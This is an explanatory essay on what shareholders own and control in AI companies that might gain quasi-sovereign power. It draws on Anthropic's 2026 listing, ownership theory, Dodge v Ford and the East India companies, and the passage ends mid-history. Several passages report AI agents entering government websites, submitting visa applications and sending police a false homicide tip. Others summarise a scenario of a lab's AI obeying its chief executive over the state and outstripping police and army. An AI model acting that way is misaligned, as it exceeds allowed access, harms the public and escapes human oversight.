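# Shareholders' property rights and control in AI companies with quasi-sovereign power

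## What a shareholder owns

A share is a transferable bundle of rights against a corporation, chiefly to vote, to receive what the corporation distributes and to sue in certain cases. Millions of people hold shares in the leading AI companies, directly or through pension and index funds, while a few founders, trustees or officials decide what those companies do. Lawyers and economists have argued for about a century over how much property, and how much control, such a shareholder has. The argument matters more if an AI company gains quasi-sovereign power, the kind of power states normally hold, such as the power to make binding rules or resist a government's orders.

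Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a convenient example because it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares of Class A common stock at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November, the day after trading began on the Nasdaq. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. One share was therefore roughly an eighteen-billionth of a company that had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of the year.

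### The share and the assets

A corporation is a legal person that can own things, borrow, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its shareholders elect a board of directors, which has the legal power to run the business. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, who run it from day to day. A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes or practical influence to decide what the company does. All other shareholders are minority shareholders, even if together they own most of the equity. At Anthropic, each Class A share has one vote, but under the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' own vehicle casts 50.1% of the general vote and a trust picks most of the board.

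Anthropic is now listed on a public stock exchange. Listing lets shareholders sell on any trading day without asking the company, and it obliges the company to publish regular accounts. But most people who buy American shares through a broker never appear on the company's register. The registered holder is a nominee of the central depository, and the buyer has what American law calls a security entitlement, which is a claim against the broker. Dividends and votes pass through the depository and the broker to the buyer.

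A shareholder owns shares in the corporation but none of its assets. The corporation owns the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), any chips it has bought, and its cash. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted about $131 billion in cash before the offering.

*Macaura v Northern Assurance* (1925) shows how strictly courts have separated a company's property from its shareholders'. Mr Macaura sold the timber on his Killymoon estate in County Tyrone to a company, Irish Canadian Sawmills, in return for 42,000 shares of £1. He and his nominees were the only shareholders, and the company also owed him £19,000. He insured the timber against fire in his own name, and two weeks later it burned. The insurers refused to pay, and the House of Lords agreed with them, even though practically the whole economic loss fell on Macaura. Lord Sumner, whose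 speech appears in legalguide.ie's *Insurance Principles I*, said that the timber belonged to the company and that "neither as creditor nor as shareholder, could he insure the company's assets".

Some courts have since dropped the insurance part of that ruling. The Supreme Court of Canada did so in 1987, and Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Insurance* dates the change in South Africa to a Western Cape High Court decision of 2013. In both countries, a prospect of financial loss can now be enough to insure a company's goods, but shareholders still do not own them. Since even a sole shareholder has no title to the company's timber, someone who holds an eighteen-billionth of a company has no title to its data centre.

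The separation also protects the shareholder. If Anthropic failed with enormous debts, its creditors could take the weights and the chips but could not claim any more money from the holder of a fully paid share. It protects the company too when a shareholder goes bankrupt, because the shareholder's creditors can reach only the share and not the company's assets.

### Eleven incidents of ownership

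"Own" is an imprecise word for all this, and the usual way to make it more precise is to use A. M. Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership". Honoré, an Oxford lawyer, listed eleven "incidents" that a full owner of an ordinary thing, such as a watch or a field, has in a mature legal system. No single incident is essential. For instance, someone can own a house while a tenant has possession of it. But a person who has all or nearly all of them is plainly an owner. The incidents apply to the holder of a Class A share as follows.

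| Incident | What a full owner has | Over the share itself | Over the company's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Exclusive control of the thing | Yes, as far as an intangible allows, usually through a broker | No |
| Right to use | Personal use and enjoyment | Little: a share has no use apart from its other rights | No, not even a right to use Claude |
| Right to manage | Deciding who uses the thing and how | Yes: the holder may vote, lend or pledge it | Only through a vote on some directors and some major changes |
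| Right to the income | What the thing earns | Yes, once the board declares a dividend | No: profit belongs to the corporation until the board pays it out |
| Right to the capital | Power to sell, consume or destroy | Yes, chiefly by sale or gift | No |
| Right to security | Keeping the thing unless the owner agrees to part with it | Partly: a freeze-out merger can force the holder to accept cash | No |
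| Transmissibility | Passing the thing to heirs | Yes | No |
| Absence of term | No date on which ownership ends | Yes, while the corporation and the class of share last | No |
| Duty to prevent harm | Not using the thing to hurt others | Very little, because of limited liability | The duty falls on the corporation |
| Liability to execution | Creditors can seize the thing for the owner's debts | Yes | No |
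| Residuary character | Rights granted to others return to the owner when they end | Yes: when a pledge or loan of the share ends | Only a claim to what is left after creditors, if the company winds up |

A shareholder is therefore close to a full owner of the share, but over the business has only a vote, a share of any payouts, and a share of what is left on liquidation. The vote's effect depends on other voters, payouts depend on the board, and liquidation depends on whoever decides to wind the company up. The incident of harm usually gets too little attention. Honoré thought ownership carried burdens as well as powers, but a shareholder in a company whose products could do great damage bears almost none of those burdens beyond the risk of losing what they paid for the share.

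### Ownership without control

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made this split famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They sorted the 200 largest American companies outside finance by who controlled them at the start of 1930. In 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, they found no shareholding big enough to matter and concluded that the managers were in control. Another 21% were controlled through what they called a legal device, such as non-voting stock or a pyramid of holding companies. In one of their examples, the bank Dillon, Read controlled the car maker Dodge Brothers, Inc., a business of about $130 million, through voting shares that had cost it less than $2.25 million.

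Berle and Means explained this as a trade in which shareholders had given up control of factories and railways ("active" property) for shares they could easily sell ("passive" property). They argued that owners who had surrendered control and responsibility had also surrendered the right to have the company run solely for them, and that the community no longer had to protect them as fully as it protects someone who owns a field. Managers were not free to run the company for their own benefit either, and the public could put its own claims ahead of both groups. This conclusion is at odds with the book's later reputation as a shareholders' charter. Anthropic is more like the companies controlled through legal devices in 1930 than the large companies with no identifiable controller, since its controllers are easy to name, but its shareholders have made the same trade.

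Economists later gave "control" a more exact meaning. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and then Hart and John Moore (1990), began from the fact that no contract covers every event, so somebody has to decide what happens to an asset when the contract doesn't specify it. They called the power to decide the residual right of control, and equated owning an asset with holding that right.

Ownership of an asset affects who will invest in a joint business, because the owner can hold out for better terms where the contract is silent. Suppose a supplier could spend 60 on tooling that suits only one AI lab and would raise the value of their joint business by 100. The lab owns the plant where the tooling goes, so it can reopen the terms once the supplier has spent the money. If the two then split the gain evenly, the supplier receives 50 and loses 10. A supplier who foresees this won't invest,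 and the two miss out on a joint gain of 40. If the supplier owned the plant, it could keep most of the 100 and would invest.

In an AI company, the decisions that no contract covers are often the largest ones, such as whether to release a model or license the weights to a government. The board makes these decisions. Shareholders have residual control only indirectly, through the power to choose the board, and in practice that power belongs to whoever has the deciding votes. A minority shareholder, such as the person with the $83 share, has a residual claim on the money but almost no residual control, and so barely counts as an owner by the economists' definition.

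### Whether shareholders own the firm

Many people say that shareholders own the company itself. In the *New York Times Magazine* of 13 September 1970, Milton Friedman called a corporate executive "an employee of the owners of the business", meaning the shareholders. He concluded that the executive should do what the shareholders want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and the ordinary rules of decency. In his view, an executive who spends company money on a social cause is spending other people's money, and in effect taxing them without a vote.

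Three writers dispute the premise that shareholders own the corporation. Jean-Philippe Robé, a French lawyer, distinguishes the corporation, a legal person that owns assets, from the firm, the whole organisation of workers, contracts, suppliers and equipment around it. The firm is not a legal object, so no one can own it, and Robé thinks shareholders own only their shares. Paddy Ireland, a British legal scholar, makes a historical argument in "Company Law and the Myth of Shareholder Ownership" (1999). Early shareholders were something like partners with a joint interest in the company's property. During the nineteenth century, courts began to treat the share as property separate from the company's land and machines, and the shareholder became a passive investor, much like a lender. Ireland argues that the language of ownership survives because it makes a lender's position sound like an owner's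 right. Lynn Stout, an American law professor, argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that a corporation owns itself, much as a person does, and that shareholders have a contract with it, as bondholders and employees do.

The critics are right on the narrow legal point, as *Macaura* shows, but this weakens Friedman's conclusion less than they tend to suppose. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, among others, have defended the priority of shareholders without appealing to ownership. They argue that shareholders have the best incentives to see the company well run because they are paid last and so bear the gains and losses of each decision at the margin. This view is compatible with everything Robé says about title. It is weaker, though, where shareholders cannot choose the board, because they then have no way to act on those incentives.

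The dispute matters when somebody overrides the shareholders, as when a board gives up profit to make a model safer or a government caps what the company may earn. If shareholders own the firm, each of these is a taking from its owners, who are owed a justification and perhaps compensation. If they own a bundle of particular rights, they have to show which right was breached, and a fall in the share price does not by itself breach any. Courts mostly take the second approach. Friedman's picture also fits Anthropic poorly on its own terms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected. It disclosed that duty on the front page of its prospectus, so anyone who bought the shares accepted that condition.

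### Why nobody can demand a dividend

The right to income is the incident of ownership that most buyers care about, but a shareholder cannot normally demand a dividend. The board decides whether to pay one and how much, and the profit belongs to the corporation until the board declares a dividend. Judges interfere with the board's decision only in extreme cases.

The standard exception is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). John and Horace Dodge, who founded the Dodge car company, owned a tenth of the Ford Motor Company. Henry Ford owned 58%, and nobody could become a director without his support. In the year to July 1916 the company made about $60 million, and it held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. It had paid $41 million in special dividends between 1911 and 1915, but Ford now announced that these would stop. The regular dividend of $1.2 million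 a year would continue, and the rest of the money would go into a huge new plant and a smelter on the River Rouge. He also cut the price of the car from $440 to $360, although the company could have sold all it made at the old price. He said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of the system. The judges thought that he expected shareholders to be "content to take what he chooses to give".

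The trial court ordered a dividend of $19.3 million and also barred the smelter and further expansion. On appeal, the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend but reversed the bans. It held that only directors can declare dividends, and that a court will intervene only for fraud, misappropriation, or a refusal to distribute a surplus that the company could divide without harming the business, if that refusal is so unreasonable that it amounts to bad faith towards the shareholders. Ford's plans would cost about $24 million. Even if the company paid for all of it at once, the court calculated, nearly $30 million would remain, with more cash arriving daily from sales. The court declined to say whether the plant was a good idea, since "judges are not business experts".

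The opinion in *Dodge v. Ford* is better known for its remark that a company of this kind exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Rhee (2023) calls the remark gratuitous, and the result supports him, because judges who meant it strictly would have had trouble allowing an expansion they believed was partly philanthropic. Roe (2021) also finds that the opinion as a whole supports shareholder primacy less strongly than its famous passage does, though he notes that a Delaware court endorsed a similar principle in *eBay v. Newmark* in 2010. Roe also doubts that the expansion was philanthropic. He argues that Ford wanted to protect a near-monopoly and keep a restless workforce from unionizing, and that admitting this in court would have undermined the strategy. On this reading, the judges deferred to the board on building the plant but overruled it on how to pay for the construction.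 That combination is odd, and the company did run out of cash in 1920.

A shareholder in an AI company is unlikely to win a dividend under this exception. The Dodge brothers won because Ford clearly had money to spare. Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026), which relays a social media post about the filing. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, several times its cash. A court that applied the Ford calculation to Anthropic would find no surplus. Directors who must weigh a public purpose can also cite that duty as a defense, which Ford's directors could not.

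### Why the share has a price anyway

If the company may never pay, the $83 needs explaining. In the textbook account a share is worth the cash that investors expect from it, discounted for the wait:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P is today's price, each D is the cash expected per share in that year, and r is the yearly return that investors require. Cash means any payment to holders, including buybacks, the price in a takeover and the proceeds of liquidation. The early terms can all be zero if the later ones are large. A holder who sells in year five still benefits from the payments expected in year thirty, because the buyer pays for the prospect of them. Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani showed in 1961 that in an idealised market, with no taxes or trading costs, shareholders are equally well off whether a company pays out a dollar or keeps it and invests it at the required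 return, because the share price rises by the amount kept.

At a required return of 10% a year, however, a share that costs $83 and pays nothing for 20 years must then be worth about $558. If the company issued no new shares, it would be worth about $10 trillion, and that value would still depend on future payments. Waiting can work out, as it did for shareholders of Alphabet and Meta, which paid their first dividends in 2024, long after they had become enormous. But if everyone were certain that shareholders would never receive cash from the company in any form, only the hope of selling to someone with the same hope would support the share price.

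Minority shareholders can reasonably expect dividends mostly because every share of a class must receive the same dividend. Ford could not pay himself a dividend without also paying the Dodges, and about $11 million of the $19.3 million was his. The rule does not protect a minority from a controller who is content to leave the money in the company, or who cares more about what the company can do than about the dividends it can pay.

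When the public bought Class A shares at $83, seven companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought 313 million non-voting Class N shares at the same price, Anthropic reported. The two classes have the same rights apart from voting and conversion. The equal price is only weak evidence that the Class A vote was worth nothing, because Class N shares generally convert into Class A when an outsider buys them, and the seven companies had business reasons to invest. Still, none of them seems to have asked for a discount for going without a vote.

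### Money, votes and enforcement

A buyer therefore needs to know whether the company's earnings will eventually reach minority shareholders in proportion to their holdings, whether shareholders' votes can decide anything, and whether a shareholder can enforce either right against people who would prefer not to comply. A shareholder can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Dodge brothers could not have outvoted Henry Ford, but they had a claim to money and a court that would back it. Ford Motor was one of the largest businesses in the world, and its directors paid the dividend on 10 July 1919 as the state court had ordered, according to *Kales v. Woodworth* (1927), a later tax case in the Eastern District of Michigan.

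## What quasi-sovereign power means and how far AI firms have it

Quasi-sovereign power is the kind of power a state has, held by a body that is not a state. A company can have only some of it. Ford Motor obeyed a court order to pay the Dodge brothers because Michigan could have enforced it. The same order would have been worth much less against a company that could safely ignore Michigan.

Large companies have other kinds of power that are easy to mistake for quasi-sovereign power. Market power is the ability to charge more, or offer worse terms, without losing many customers. A drug maker with the only patent on a medicine has a lot of it, but a legislature can still cap the price. Lobbying influence is the ability to persuade officials, who still make the decision and can reverse it.

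A government's dependence on a contractor comes closer to quasi-sovereign power. If only one company can service an air force's engines, it can charge a great deal and do a lot of damage by working slowly. But it still has to obey its contract and the law, and in time the air force can find another supplier. Dependence becomes such power only when the contractor can refuse and the government can neither replace it nor force it to comply. The US Department of War was able to replace Anthropic, at least in large part. After the two clashed over military use of Claude, the department announced in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

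### Property as power over people

Roman lawyers distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. In *Property and Sovereignty*, the American philosopher Cohen (1927) argued that this distinction hides how property works. He pointed out that a property right is a relation between the owner and other people, essentially the right to keep them away from the thing. Anyone who needs the thing must get the owner's consent, so the owner can make them do something in return. The owner's power over them grows with their need for the thing.

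Cohen added that property law also determines who will get goods that do not exist yet. When a court rules that a gas company is entitled to a 6% return, it assigns the company part of what society will produce, which he compared to the power to tax. Large owners can also command the work of people who have no other way to live. Cohen thought these two powers together were the essence of political sovereignty, and concluded that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings".

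Cohen wanted the public to judge large property as it would judge a government. His comparison was not an argument against private property, since people always need some form of government. He thought the law should impose positive duties on powerful owners, as it already did by requiring landlords to light halls and provide fire escapes. He also thought a legislature could sometimes abolish valuable property without compensating its owners, as Prohibition had done to brewers and distillers, though he admitted he had no theory of where to draw the line. By this reasoning, the more an AI company resembles a government, the weaker its shareholders' claim to compensation.

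Most of those shareholders would not wield the power themselves. Cohen observed that financiers often rule through other people's money. He mentioned a buyer who paid several million dollars for shares of little inherent value because they carried control of a large life insurance company. In his terms, the holder of a Class A share in Anthropic has *dominium* over the share, while any *imperium* belongs to whoever controls the company.

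The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in *Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference*, objects that Cohen's comparison conflates two kinds of authority. Owners and sovereigns can both tell others what to do, but about different matters, and Ripstein thinks that people who forget this end up treating property as a kind of stewardship or the state as a very large estate. The law professor Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, accepts that both are forms of power over people but denies that one must shrink as the other grows. For example, owners want a strong state when they deal with strangers, to stop thieves. An AI company needs the same protection for its model weights, which would lose much of their value if anyone could copy them with impunity.

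Ripstein's objection holds for most of what AI companies do. A lab that declines a customer is using an ordinary owner's right to refuse. Cohen's argument applies only where people need what a company offers and cannot get it elsewhere.

### Force and its substitutes

The best-known test of a state, from the sociologist Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), is whether a community successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state permits, so a company with armed guards is not a state. Even the East India companies, which had armies, fought under state charters. No AI company claims any right to use force, so none comes close to being sovereign on Weber's test.

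This test is not enough on its own, because a company can get its way without force. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) himself defined power more broadly, as the probability of carrying out one's will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Elon Musk had this sort of power in Ukraine, which relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX, after Russia invaded in 2022. Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. Musk refused, and the Pentagon could not change his mind, according to GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*.

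Weber's history of the state is more useful here than his definition of it. He described how monarchs took weapons, offices and revenue from the nobles who had owned them, until the state controlled all the means of administration and its officials owned none. A government partly reverses that process when it rents AI models from a private company to run its offices and army, because the company can withdraw them.

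### Governing an activity, or the digital world

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, uses the term "functional sovereignty" for a company's rule over an activity, such as retail or room-letting, rather than a territory. His example in the LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty* is Amazon, which sets the terms on which other merchants sell and also settles their disputes with buyers. Pasquale argues that this process reinforces itself. As courts enforce arbitration clauses and restrict class actions, a cheated buyer does better to complain to Amazon than to sue, which makes the courts matter even less. He also describes cities bidding for Amazon's second headquarters. Chicago offered to let the company keep $1.32 billion of its workers' income taxes, and Stonecrest, Georgia, offered to make Jeff Bezos mayor of a 345-acre annex.

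The best reply to Pasquale is that Amazon has its power only as long as the law allows it. By his own account, Amazon came to judge buyers' disputes because the law pushed buyers out of the courts, and a legislature could let them back in. Cities are also a poor test of sovereignty, since they have only the powers that a higher government allows them. The reply is weaker in practice if no legislature ever acts.

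The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the biggest technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space (quoted in Axios, *Treating tech giants as nation-states*, 2021). He called the resulting order "technopolar". Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, replied that the companies get their privileges from governments. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces his examples, which include limited liability, legal personhood and the Chinese company Huawei, which lost access to chips when a government blocked the sales. Walt's point is especially strong for shareholders, because state law creates their shares, and a company that escaped the state would also escape the rules that make those shares worth owning.

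By 2025, Bremmer had changed his view, according to GZERO Media's article. He thought states had regained ground through export bans and industrial policy, and he worried more about a fusion of state and corporate power. In *How technology is reshaping the world order*, the legal scholar Bradford (2026) explains that a government able to restrain the companies might still hold back because it needs them for economic growth and national security. Such a government is in a very different position from one that lacks the power to act, although the two can look the same for years.

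### Five tests

Taken together, these arguments suggest five tests of quasi-sovereign power:

1. The company makes rules that people cannot practically escape.
2. It judges disputes under those rules, as the authority that decides and not merely as one of the parties.
3. It commands the means to coerce people, including the ability to break into or disable their computers.
4. Governments bargain with it as a near equal.
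5. Its home state cannot effectively compel it.

The fifth matters most to shareholders, who rely on the home state's courts. In December 2026 the leading AI companies only partly meet the first, third and fourth, and fail the second and fifth.

AI firms' rules reach many people. OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), more than the population of any country except India and China. But a user who dislikes OpenAI's rules can leave. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) called ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable" and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. A business that has built one lab's model into its products would find it harder to leave, though the Department of War mostly did so.

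The labs also depend on other companies for computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips, and the top five developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Five large American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) then owned 71% of the total, by Epoch AI's count. Google is the exception among the leading developers because it owns about a quarter of the world's supply.

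These shares could change quickly. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power between them. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's total triples, their joint share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

Cyber capacity is the labs' nearest equivalent to an army. Cotra notes that AI systems can now find so many weaknesses in important software that developers need AI to fix them in time. Some agents have also gone where they should not. OpenAI has admitted that its agents entered the websites of the Commerce Department and the federal stock market regulator (Görgen, 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*). A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).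 The companies did not intend these incidents, so they are evidence of what the models can do but not of the companies' power to direct them. No lab is known to have used its models to coerce anyone.

The main evidence for near-equal bargaining between AI companies and the government comes from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a joint set of voluntary safety standards (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Görgen points out that the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The document looks more like a treaty than a statute, since a government does not normally need a company's signature to regulate it. But the administration could have regulated the companies and preferred not to.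 Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised that preference.

Within about two weeks, the White House was giving orders again. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip and misused government websites, a White House task force told AI companies to report security incidents and repair any harm. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that the process was "not optional". Smaller countries have less to bargain with. Ukraine, for example, could only ask Musk for coverage. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) argues that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era.

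The home state still has strong power over the labs. When the US government imposed an export control on Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, the company withdrew them and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue its case. In a Straits Times column, *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), Ross Douthat foresaw a US government that could switch off models on which whole economies depend. But it is easier for a government to stop a company from doing something than to make it act. The Department of War responded to its dispute with Anthropic largely by turning to other suppliers, which was possible only because other suppliers existed.

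| Test | December 2026 | Deciding fact | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules people cannot escape | Partly met | About a billion people use OpenAI's products, but rivals offer close substitutes | One lab pulls far ahead, or all the labs adopt the same binding rules |
| Judging disputes | Not met | A lab can close an account, but it is then a party to the dispute, and the courts stay open | AI agents make most contracts through one company's system, and that company settles the quarrels |
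| Means of coercion | Partly met | Models can find serious software weaknesses, but no lab is known to have used them to coerce anyone | A lab's models can break into systems that nobody else can defend |
| Near-equal bargaining | Partly met | The president and the companies signed joint standards, and the White House soon issued demands anyway | A government accepts binding duties to a company in return for access to its models |
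| Home state cannot compel | Not met | Anthropic obeyed the export control of June 2026 | The police and army cannot work without one company's AI, and it obeys the company first |

Common rules are perhaps the closest of these changes to happening. VandeHei and Allen report that the companies may come to regulate each other as well as themselves. If they did so strictly, a user who broke one lab's rules would gain nothing by moving to another, even though no lab was dominant.

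Cotra describes an event that could change most of the answers at once, in which AI speeds up its own research. If AI capability doubles once a year on some measure, a company with a three-month lead has AI that is about 19% more capable than its rivals'. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the company's AI eight times as capable. Cotra thinks that everyone else, including the police and the army, might then need the leader's AI to protect them from that same AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive over the ordinary chain of command, the government could no longer rely on its own forces. The company might also keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

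This depends on a sudden acceleration and on a government that does not intervene. The events of June and October 2026 make such inaction less likely, at least in the United States. Cotra proposes legally requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law over the company, with an outside body checking both. Either rule would limit what a founder or trustee could do with the company, without requiring a shareholder vote.

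## What happened to shareholders of the chartered companies

The Dutch and English East India companies had far more governmental power than any AI company has today. They were chartered companies, meaning trading companies to which a state had given governmental powers. They ruled territory, ran courts and fought wars while investors in Amsterdam and London traded their shares. In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman explain that European rulers wanted power on other continents but could not afford to build it themselves, so they let private investors pay for it. Shareholders in both companies ended up without control of what they had paid for, and only the English shareholders collected their income until their company's last year.

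### A company without a shareholders' meeting

In 1602 the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, merged several rival firms into the Dutch East India Company and gave it a 21-year monopoly of Dutch trade with Asia. In Asia, the charter let the company build forts, keep armed forces, appoint governors and judges, and make agreements with foreign rulers in the States General's name (Reynders 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). Governors swore loyalty to both the States General and the company. At home, the government could not use the company's ships or cannon without the company's consent.

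Investors put about 6.4 million guilders into the Dutch East India Company, but they could not vote and had no shareholder meetings. The charter named more than 70 directors for life, and provincial or city governments filled vacancies from lists that the directors drew up. *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010) points out that only six of the charter's 46 articles dealt with shareholders. Those articles entitled them to full accounts and the option to withdraw their money after ten years, and to a dividend once the available cash reached 5% of the capital.

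These terms seemed less strange to investors then than they do now. Earlier Dutch firms had lasted for a single voyage (de Jongh 2010, *Shareholder Activism at the Dutch East India Company 1622*). An investor who distrusted the directors could take the proceeds and stay out of the next voyage, which gave the directors a reason to treat investors well. Under the new charter, investors would have that chance only once in ten years.

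The States General wanted the Dutch East India Company to fight Spain and Portugal, and the directors came to put war before trade. Some investors in the fleet of 1602 had kept their money out of the new company, and within three years they were collecting large dividends while the company's shareholders received nothing. According to Gelderblom and colleagues, the company's share price fell from 140% of face value in 1605 to 80% in 1606.

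In January 1609 Isaac Le Maire, a former director of the Dutch East India Company and one of its largest shareholders, wrote to Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the republic's most senior official, to complain that the company sent out too few ships, borrowed too much and paid no dividends. He also accused the directors of enriching themselves and trying to avoid the accounts due in 1612. Le Maire had his own motives, as he had left the board in 1605, possibly under suspicion of fraud, and wanted to start a rival company. He and his partners also sold shares they did not own, hoping to push the price so low that investors would demand their money back in 1612. The price fell, and the province of Holland responded by banning such sales.

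The Dutch East India Company paid its first dividend in 1610, in mace, which it overvalued. In November 1613 the States General let the company continue without presenting its accounts, which also meant that shareholders could not withdraw their money. Gelderblom and colleagues call this a "flagrant contravention of the charter". The company, which historians often praise as an early example of permanent capital, acquired that capital by breaking a promise to its shareholders. From then on, they could exit only by selling their shares.

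Shareholders still made some money. De Jongh puts their dividends under the first charter at about 7.5% a year, while short-term interest rates fell from about 8% to 5.5%. That was a poor return for the risk of financing a distant war, though it did not amount to confiscation.

### The revolt of the 1620s

When the directors again produced no accounts in 1622, shareholders with almost 40% of the capital began a public campaign accusing them of using the company to enrich themselves. The directors' commission included 1% of the cost of fitting out each fleet, so they earned more when a fleet cost more. The protesters wanted regular accounts and a say in choosing directors, and they cited the English company as a model.

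The timing helped the protesters because the charter was due for renewal and the States General was also looking for investors in a new West India Company. They discouraged people from subscribing to the new company, which worked because the government needed money they could withhold.

The charter of 1623 gave the protesting shareholders substantial concessions on paper. It let large shareholders help nominate directors, provided in principle for yearly dividends, and created a committee of nine large shareholders who could inspect the company's letters and warehouses and advise its board. The protesters also wanted the nine to have votes. Six of the seven provinces agreed, but Holland blocked the change. Many directors were mayors or sat in Holland's government, so the protesters were appealing to the people they accused. De Jongh finds that in practice the directors frustrated many of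 the reforms.

Holland had also forbidden the protesters to sue for their rights under the old charter. Dutch courts did enforce other claims against the company. They heard disputes over who owned a share, and Le Maire won a case after the company seized property from an expedition he had backed. According to the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's *Isaac Le Maire*, the courts ruled in 1619 that the company had acted unlawfully, and he received compensation in 1622. Shareholders could therefore get a remedy for ordinary wrongs, but not for wrongs the government had approved.

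A war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 wrecked the Dutch East India Company's finances. After the revolution of 1795, the new Batavian Republic replaced the directors with a state committee. The republic took over the company's territories and debts, and World History Encyclopedia dates the formal dissolution to 1799. Taking on the debts helped the company's lenders but did little for its shareholders, whose claim to what was left after the debts was worth almost nothing because the company could not pay them.

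### How English shareholders lost their say

Shareholders in the English company, founded in 1600, started with much more control than those in its Dutch rival. They elected a governor and 24 other officers every year, could dismiss them early, and at first had one vote each regardless of how much they had invested. The company started with less power than the Dutch one. Its first charter did not explicitly grant it the right to wage war or conduct diplomacy, according to the commentary in *Charter of the East India Company*. It gained such powers later, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal.

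By then, each shareholder with at least £500 of stock had only one vote in the Court of Proprietors, the company's shareholders' meeting. Rich shareholders got round this limit by transferring £500 blocks to friends, who voted as they were asked and later returned the stock. In 1763, Robert Clive, who had led the company's conquest of Bengal, used about £100,000 of stock to create 200 votes in a fight over the board.

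The taxes of Bengal made control of the company more valuable. In 1766 and 1767 the proprietors voted to raise the dividend from 6% to 10% and then to 12.5%, before Parliament limited it to 10%. By 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy. Parliament lent it £1.4 million, capped the dividend at 6% until it repaid the loan, and passed the Regulating Act of 1773. The act raised the minimum holding for a vote to £1,000 of stock, required shareholders to hold it for at least a year before voting, and gave the largest holders up to four votes. The waiting period curbed the abuse of lending stock to friends so that they could vote, because few people would lend it for a whole year. The higher minimum also took the vote away from more than 1,200 smaller shareholders, including those who had not taken part in the abuse.

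The shareholders who still had a vote could overrule the directors on policy. In 1782 the House of Commons wanted the company to recall Warren Hastings, its governor-general in Bengal. The directors agreed, but the shareholders reversed their decision. Two years later, Pitt's India Act put a government Board of Control over the company's rule in India and barred shareholders from overturning any directors' decision that the Board had approved. Under the *East India Company Act 1793*, the king chose the Board's members and could remove them at will. Shareholders still elected the directors, who continued to hand out well-paid jobs in India, but the shareholders had lost their power over war, taxes and treaties.

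### Stock into annuity

The East India Company's charter was due for renewal in 1833, and ministers wanted the company to stop trading. They proposed that it surrender all its assets to the Crown but continue governing India. In return, shareholders would receive 10.5% a year on their stock for forty years, paid from Indian taxes. The government could then redeem the annuity at £100 for every £5 5s of yearly income, according to the proprietors' resolution in The Gazette. Each £100 of stock paid £10 10s a year, so its redemption price was £200.

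The proprietors were willing to accept the terms if the government secured their money. They asked for a guarantee fund large enough to redeem the stock after forty years, and for the company to govern India for at least twenty more years. They also wanted the right to demand repayment if the company later lost that role, and a way to make its disputes with the Board public. Ministers refused to make the disputes public and limited the fund to £2 million, although the directors thought about £3 million was necessary. Redeeming the company's £6 million of stock at double its face value would cost £12 million. At 3.5% compound interest, £3 million would grow to £11.9 million in forty years, but £2 million would grow to only £7.9 million. The proprietors accepted the smaller fund anyway.

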